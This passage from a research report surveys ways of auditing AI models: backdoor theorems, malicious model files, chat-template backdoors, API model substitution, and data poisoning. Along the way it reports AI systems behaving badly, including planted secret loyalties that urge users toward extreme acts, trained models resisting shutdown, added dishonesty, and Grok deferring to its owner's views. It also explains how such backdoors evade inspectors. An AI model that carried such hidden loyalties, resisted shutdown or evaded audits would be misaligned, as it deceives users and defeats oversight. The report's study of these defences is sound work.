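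The competition included a much simpler property of language. Its proposers wanted a classifier to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, however the user words the question. They took example questions, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifiers had to prove that a small network gave the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing those variants. But the box also contains points that match no sentence, and another paraphrase could fall outside it. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers.

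In another set of problems, a network generated pictures of a car at a requested distance. No formula defines what a car 20 meters away looks like, so the property to be proved relied on a second network that estimated the distance from the picture. A proof of that property shows that the two networks agree. Someone could replace "does not deceive" with "a deception classifier never flags the output" in the same way, but the proof would not rule out deception that the classifier misses.

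A proof requires a precisely stated property, which is easier to write for ordinary code than for a model. The rules of a programming language define exactly what a memory error is, so an engineer can state, and sometimes prove, that a program never causes one. Developers could use such proofs for the code around a model, for instance to show that every output passes through a filter.

### Backdoors that inspectors can't find

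Some properties are easy to state but infeasible to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm can deliver a classifier with a backdoor and keep the secret key to it. With the key, the firm can find a slight change to any application that makes the classifier give the opposite decision.

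Let A be any test that the bank might use to flag suspicious classifiers. The test has to be efficient, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr(A flags h̃) − Pr(A flags h)|

is negligible. Any efficient test then flags backdoored classifiers about as often as it raises false alarms on honest ones. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every efficient test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that can read every weight.

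The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Modern cryptography already depends on this assumption. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights will look normal, so an inspector who reads them may notice something odd. Even then, no efficient search will find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The bank can't use altered applications it has already caught to help it produce new ones.

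The white-box theorems cover far fewer networks. They apply to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training sets only the output layer. One theorem covers hidden layers that compute cosines (random Fourier features), and the other covers ReLU layers. For the cosine networks, an inspector with all the weights and the training data can still only guess whether there is a backdoor. Auditing the training code wouldn't help either, unless someone also verified that the random numbers used in training were generated honestly. The proofs rely on mathematical problems that no one has yet found an efficient way to solve, so an inspector with unlimited computing time could still find the backdoor.

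These theorems also limit formal verification. Suppose a training method produced only classifiers whose decisions no small change to the input could reverse, and someone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them. A correct verifier would never certify a backdoored classifier, because a small change to any input could reverse its decision. If the verifier were also efficient and certified the honest classifiers, it could tell the two apart, which undetectability rules out. So a correct, efficient verifier could not certify more than a small fraction of the honest classifiers.

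Later papers extended the white-box result to more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. With a further assumption, the result also covers language models. It is purely theoretical, because the form of obfuscation it needs is still impractical. It also compares obfuscated networks only with each other, so it does not apply if an inspector sees the network before obfuscation.

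Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested their backdoors against three practical scanners, which on average flagged backdoored and clean models at rates only 12 percentage points apart. Their theorem compares a backdoored model with a copy of the clean one that has random noise added to its weights. An inspector who has the original weights can find changes by comparing the files. One who treats any sign of added noise as suspicious might also catch the backdoored model, but would also reject some harmless ones.

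| Result | Networks covered | What the inspector has | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | One random hidden layer, cosine or ReLU | All weights | Certain lattice problems (cosine) or planted-pattern problems (ReLU) are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the developer obfuscates after training | All weights | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |
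| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | All weights | A planted-pattern problem is hard |

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine backdoor with standard numerical software. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests.

### Flaws that nobody planted

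These theorems all involve an adversary who designs a model to defeat inspection, so they matter most to someone who downloads a model from a stranger. A developer who worries that its own training accidentally produced a hidden objective has a different problem, because nobody chose a secret key or tried to hide anything.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues make this point about their own impossibility result in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since reverse-engineering networks is still a research problem. So the theorems don't show that accidental flaws are undetectable, but no one has a method guaranteed to find them.

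### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo n (wrapping around to zero at n, as a clock does at 12) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. All three runs are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is almost certainly right. An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting the program's answer for one particular pair,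 because the procedure hardly ever runs the program on that pair.

The same approach works on a machine learning model if the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs only black-box access and doesn't have to trust the model. The corrected answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. But the defender must know a rule that relates the correct answer to one question to the correct answers to random others, like the one that exists for addition. Nobody has found such a rule for replies to arbitrary prompts.

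Simpler remedies have weaker guarantees. The 2022 paper proposes averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, so an attacker who knows their size can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. The same paper proves that some backdoors survive any amount of further training by gradient descent, the standard training method. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, further training weakened their backdoors only inconsistently.

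### Catching the trigger in use

A defender can also wait for a trigger to arrive. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an ordinary function f that labels each input 0 or 1. Chance then picks a trigger x* from D. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function f* that differs from it on the trigger but on at most a small share ε of all inputs:

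P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. It can read the whole function and has to say which pair it received.

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of possible functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns new functions from small samples of the given function's answers, then takes a vote among their answers on the suspicious input. Few of the samples include an altered answer, so the vote usually matches f. If the vote differs from the given function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

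This strategy is also fast for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under the same cryptographic assumptions that Kalavasis and colleagues use, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. This class is broad enough to contain obfuscated programs.

For decision trees, reading the function's structure is much faster than learning a new function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k tests to reach handles only one input in 2^k. A backdoor that affects few inputs therefore has to involve a deep leaf, and the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the current input reaches. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense. They also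 describe a logic formula with a backdoor in which each component behaves unremarkably on its own, so a monitor that looked for rare activity in one component at a time would miss the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues were motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. The game represents this imperfectly because it assumes the trigger is chosen at random, whereas in a deceptive model the training process itself would produce the conditions for bad behavior. Learning a replacement function might reproduce the same flaw, so they have more hope for mechanistic defenses. A developer inspecting its own model also has the full record of how training produced it, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record might be enough to identify the trigger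 even if the weights are hard to read.

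## Inspecting files, configurations and written specifications

An examiner doesn't need a theory of neural networks to read the file that contains a model, the settings around it or the developer's written rules. People designed these for programs or other people to read, so inspection can conclusively answer some questions about them.

### Model files

Weights are numbers, but some file formats store them with instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. The best known is Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order when someone loads the model. Some of them fetch functions from elsewhere on the computer and call them. Most files use these instructions only to rebuild the model, but an attacker can use them to run any command before the model answers its first prompt.

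*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle files in 929, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A scanner reads the instructions without carrying them out. Some scanners flag functions on a list of dangerous ones, some flag any function not on a list of safe ones, and some do both. But harmless and malicious files often call the same functions. Many files for object-detection models, for example, rebuild the model with a general-purpose lookup function that also appears in attacks. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which Hugging Face labeled malicious test files "Safe" although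 none of its scanners supported their format.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, also called DITTO, that simulates loading a file and records how the file would use each suspicious function. A language model then checks whether that use is consistent with rebuilding a model. They compared the scanner with three older ones on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested files by running them instead. Their system, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input and records the system calls it makes. They scanned 145,000 models from three public sites and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the computer, had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. The last column of the table shows how many of the 41 each older scanner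 caught.

| Scanner | Benchmark files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Share of the 41 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 80% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | not tested |

The benchmark's error rates exclude files that a scanner failed to open, which may partly explain why PickleScan missed no malicious files in the benchmark but missed nearly half of the 41. Fickling's 80% means little because it also flagged almost every harmless file. DITTO's results depend on which language model does the judging. With one substitute model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of those it missed were simple demonstrations of an attack and did no real damage.

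Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when attacks are this rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.7% of 145,000 files would raise about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly 25 for each malicious model that Ali and Case found. Nobody knows how many malicious models they missed. ModelShield can't detect code that never runs during the test, including code that runs only on a particular input, so Ali and Case recommend it as a complement to static scanning. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) compared four static tools on deliberately poisoned files and likewise found it risky for an organization to rely on any single tool when deciding which models to admit.

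Safer formats avoid most of this problem. Safetensors and GGUF files hold only data of predefined types, so loading one runs no code from the file unless the loading program has a bug. An examiner who confirms that a model is in such a format has ruled out a whole class of attack without searching for examples of it. Publishers who stay with pickle can ask users to load their files with a restricted loader, which refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. These loaders also reject some harmless models; according to Qin and colleagues, one rejected 51 of 252.

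None of these checks provides evidence about how the model will behave. A Safetensors file can hold the weights of a backdoored model, because the backdoor is in the values of the weights and the format restricts only their type.

### Configuration

A GGUF file usually also contains a chat template, a short program that runs every time someone uses the model and turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a changed template can act as a backdoor by adding hidden instructions when a trigger appears. Across 18 models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while accuracy did not measurably fall on prompts without it. The weights were identical to the originals, and Hugging Face's scanners, which look for other kinds of threat, raised no warning.

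Reading works better for templates than for weights, because an examiner can compare a template line by line with the one the original developer published, and any addition will stand out. Fogel and colleagues warn that this comparison also flags the templates that many organizations customize for good reasons, so somebody has to read the differences. That may be manageable, though, because the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

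Inspecting tool permissions can show that an agent is unable to take a particular action. For example, an agent can't send email if the software around it provides no way to do so, whatever its weights contain. The examiner has to check that ordinary code enforces the limit and that no other tool, such as one for running arbitrary commands, offers a way around it. A system prompt instruction not to send email is much weaker, since it works only if the model obeys.

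The effect of a system prompt is hard to predict from its text. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that Anthropic added to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. A reader would have expected shorter answers. Anthropic released the change on April 16, 2026, after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. When users complained, engineers ran broader tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

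Two other changes had already made the product worse that spring. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session. Human and automated code review missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the relevant code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that none of the three changes affected the weights. An auditor who had approved the weights in February would therefore have found them unchanged in April, even though the product worked noticeably worse.

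The effect can be far larger than 3%. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had 11 models decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its system prompt stressed security and 97% when it stressed efficiency. More detailed instructions didn't always help. Telling models to look for specific warning signs lowered the share of phishing emails caught by some that already did well, by up to 19 percentage points, apparently because they stopped considering other signs.

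Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the general point as

B = f(M, S, C),

where B is the behavior of the deployed system, M the weights, S the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and C the context, such as who the users are and who supervises the system. Evidence about M alone does not determine B. Approval of the scaffolding doesn't carry over to new weights either. In their experiment with three leading models, an instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. An approval therefore has to name the whole combination, and a change to any part of it is a reason to test again.

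### Checking that it is the same model

If the examiner and the user both have the model's files, they can check in seconds whether their copies match. Each computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the file, and they compare the results. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a hash under a modern standard. A hash of the weights alone wouldn't have changed in the Claude Code episode, so a careful examiner would also record hashes of the template, the system prompt and the software that runs the model.

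Most people use models through an interface that returns only text, so they have no file to check. A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular services. In their main test, they asked a set of chosen questions and compared the answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the same test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

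However, a service could pass the identity test and still perform differently from the official model. The test identified the advertised model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at all three services, yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why. Under one type of attack, the official model's score for harmful answers was 0.90, while the services scored about 0.67, so anyone testing Gemini's safety through them would have thought it safer than it was.

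Subtler substitutions are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied quantized models, which store each weight with less precision to save memory. Programs trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers did better on some large models, but it stopped working when the provider substituted only 20% of the answers. Users couldn't check for identical output either, because even with randomness turned off, the same model gave different text on different providers' hardware and software. Like Volkswagen, a provider could also detect tests, by recognizing the questions auditors tend to ask, and send only those questions to the genuine model.

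Some interfaces also report the probability of each word, which makes a substitution much easier to spot, but providers can stop reporting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, works from text alone if the auditor has a copy of the advertised model. The auditor runs each returned answer through that copy and calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how improbable the word at position t is under the advertised model, Hₜ is the average of sₜ over words the model itself would generate at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for that shift. A substitute model tends to produce individual answers that still score above 3 after the correction. The auditor counts these answers and compares the total with the count under honest settings.

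At 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. In one of the other three settings, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It also can't check models whose weights are secret, which include most leading models.

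Hardware attestation lets users check which model a provider is running without statistical tests. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the processor, and the chip signs a statement of exactly which software and weights it has loaded. The user checks the signature and compares the statement with the hashes that the examiner recorded. In a small test by Cai and colleagues, attestation reduced the number of words a busy server could produce by about 3%. Users must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to take part. Since a hash doesn't reveal the weights, developers could in principle use attestation for secret models too.

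### Written specifications

Several developers publish long specifications, called model specs or constitutions, in ordinary language rather than as formal properties that a verifier can prove. A careful reader can find conflicting rules with no order of priority, situations that no rule covers, and words such as "harmful" that two people would apply differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on models' stated and actual preferences, describes how such flaws leave decisions to the people who rank answers for training and to the training process itself, so the model learns choices that nobody wrote down.

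Reading a specification alone doesn't show which of its flaws matter in practice. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for these flaws by comparing models' behavior, because models trained to follow a clear specification should make similar choices. The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and generated requests that force a choice between values. They gave the requests to models from several developers, scored how strongly each answer favored each value, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models.

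More than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. These counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. Models from different developers may also disagree because their developers want different things, so disagreement among models trained on the same specification is better evidence of a flaw in it. The researchers found such cases for OpenAI's model spec, which they described as the only detailed one then public. *Mind the Gap* reports that high disagreement strongly predicted contradictions and ambiguities in the text.

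Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a rule is clear, since the models could share a tendency unrelated to the rule. Agreement is also not evidence that the rule is good.

Even a specification without gaps or contradictions would be evidence only of what the developer intended. A language model does not execute its specification the way a computer executes a program's code. The document affects the weights only through training examples, ratings and rewards, and each of these can depart from the text. Even if every example followed the rules, the model could learn a different pattern that also fits the examples. Volkswagen's engineers knew that their description of the emission controls was incomplete, but an AI developer could publish an honest and complete account of how its model should behave without knowing that the model behaves differently.

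## Inspecting training data

Training data shape a model's behavior more directly than a specification does, and most are text that a person can read. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a very large amount of text, which developers collect mostly from the web. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes checking those documents by hand as "virtually impossible". Fine-tuning datasets, which developers use later to teach a model how to behave, are much smaller, so inspectors can often read every example.

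### Filters, raters, records and attribution

Filtering is the least resource-intensive method. A filter removes documents that match fixed rules, such as a list of banned words or websites. A filter can cover a whole pretraining corpus, but it misses whatever its designers did not anticipate. It can also remove harmless text, including accounts of marginalized people's experiences.

A language model can read each sample and rate how concerning it is. It can detect problems that a search based on a fixed list would miss, but it costs more to run, and it flags some harmless samples and misses some concerning ones.

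Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, including which model generated it, if one did. They are useful when the content looks harmless, but only if they are complete. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes an insider who hacks into a developer's systems and inserts untracked training data. A developer could catch this by hashing the files the training run reads and comparing the result with the hash of the approved dataset, as long as the insider can't change the hashes too.

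Data attribution works backward from a behavior to the training examples that contributed to it. Ideally, a researcher would retrain the model without each example and see what changed, but this is far too expensive. Influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, estimate the answer from a single trained model. Let θ be the weights, f(θ) a measure of the behavior (such as the log-probability of a particular answer), L(z, θ) the model's error on training example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. Giving z slightly more weight in training changes f at the rate

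−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The result is large and positive if learning from z moves the weights in a direction that also strengthens the behavior. H is too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. Attribution can help explain a flaw that someone has already observed, but it can't be used without a behavior to trace.

If an inspector finds a bad example in the training data, it suggests what to test for but does not prove that the model learned from it. If the inspector finds none, the strength of this as evidence of clean data depends on how much of the data they read and whether they would have recognized a bad example.

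### The secret loyalty experiment

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried both black-box testing and data inspection on models with a planted flaw. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to have a narrow secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to favor a particular person or group under specific conditions. These models encouraged users to take extreme, harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Each model did this in about 70% of new test conversations with such users, and in at most 2.5% of those where the user lacked such views or supported a different politician.

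The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five prompting techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the beginning of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each model gave 150 answers at each level. An answer counted as a detection only if it revealed this specific loyalty, and the researchers checked every apparent detection by hand.

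| Level | What the auditor knew | Detected, 1.5B | Detected, 7B | Detected, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

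The most successful technique at level 4 was to question the 7B model directly, which worked in five of 30 attempts. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared in these conversations at the first three levels. At level 5 it appeared in 40% to 50% of them, but the original 1.5B model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor without an unmodified model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

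Auditors who don't know the politician could try every plausible combination of politician and condition. With 100 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations.

To test data inspection, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or hidden objectives, so it had less information than even the level 1 auditors. They also trained three more 7B models on data diluted with ordinary conversations. These models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the relevant test conversations. The table shows the results for 100 conversations from each diluted dataset.

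| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Each sample contained two false alarms. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, and the counts are too small to show whether the rater did any worse. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and the rater gave nine of them its top score of 5. If one conversation in 100 is both poisoned and rated 5, as in the most diluted sample, a new sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none.

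Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to prompt an investigation. That is reasonable when someone has to read only three. But if 0.1% of a million conversations were poisoned, and the rater still caught about 40% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, it would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones.

The poisoned data was also easy to detect because it contained tens of thousands of conversations that openly showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. In the same setup, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase needed fewer than 1,000 examples, which suggests that simpler planted behaviors leave fewer poisoned examples to find.

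### Looking for 250 documents

In pretraining, the poisoned share can be far smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's 260 billion training tokens (word pieces).

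If an inspector reads a random share s of a corpus that contains k poisoned documents, the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − s)^k.

If k = 250 documents are poisoned, an inspector must read 1.2% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the others were about as long, the corpus held 155 million documents, and 1.2% of it is more than 1.8 million. At one minute per document, reading that many would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. A sample of 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned one.

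The inspector would also have to tell the document apart from the harmless gibberish that is plentiful on the web. A language model could read the whole corpus, but if it wrongly flagged one document in 1,000, it would raise 155,000 false alarms while looking for 250 documents.

An imperfect filter can still help. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. However, an attacker who expected the filter could plant 625 documents so that 250 remained.

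Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Inspection is more practical at this scale, since a language model can read 100,000 examples. In the pretraining experiments, the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a gibberish backdoor survived such fine-tuning when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, but the models had at most 7 billion weights.

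### Ordinary data with unexpected effects

An inspector may read every training example and still not foresee what a model will learn from them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. An inspector might well have noticed the flaws in the code without predicting this effect.

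*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's report on the next version, Opus 4.8, a dataset for teaching business skills had made Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the company learned this only after releasing the model.

Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that each caused one of eight unwanted or odd behaviors in models trained on them. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. In 72% of cases, the behavior also appeared in all five other models trained on the same data.

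Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviors each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, was right 86% of the time. Comparing the model with random guessing somewhat overstates its skill, because two-thirds of the datasets made models resist being shut down. Always giving that answer would have scored 67%, better than the researchers. When only the behavior that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

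These figures don't show how often ordinary training data have hidden side effects, because the search favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training on the same data.

Sometimes no particular dataset may be responsible for a model's unwanted behavior. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 looked up the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before it answered some political questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a search of the training data would have found no examples planted to cause the behavior.

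### Subliminal learning

Training data are hardest to inspect when the unwanted trait has no visible connection to the content. Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, an effect they call subliminal learning.

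Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, then had it write numbers. They deleted 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students with aligned teachers. Training a student on solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

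The trait passed only between models that started from the same weights or behaved very similarly at the start. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and the idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both begin with the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step of size η moves the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

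Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

For any input, the student moves toward the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to it. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee does not apply. The theorem covers one small step and does not predict how strongly a student will show a particular trait.

The same file of numbers can therefore be harmless for one model and harmful for another. A person can't tell which by reading the file, but a record of the model that wrote it would show whether there is a risk. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to track where data and models come from.

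Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In experiments on open models, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. But Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes the models in which the effect was most reliable. A trait that appears with only one system prompt is also still a problem for testers, who may use a different prompt and miss it.

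### Recovering a hidden trait

Two recent methods detect such traits by using the data to run or train a model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that a teacher often gets its trait from a system prompt. They look for the system prompt s that makes the dataset most probable, by minimizing the average of

−log p(y | x, s)

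over its questions x and answers y. In theory, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest value. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the method first finds a set of numbers that works well in place of a prompt. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

The method recovered 20 prompts from number sequences written by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. GPT-5.4 mini could see examples from the datasets and propose prompts over many rounds, but it never named the right animal. One of its best attempts described a solver of number puzzles. The method also found traits in datasets that had not passed them on to a student model under the usual training procedure. When Hu and colleagues changed the training procedure, some student models did pick up the trait,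 so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The theory assumes that the trait came from a prompt and that nobody filtered the teacher's answers.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, don't need the trait to come from a prompt. They train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each dataset changes the weights. Different tasks require different skills, so most of the change varies between datasets, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is

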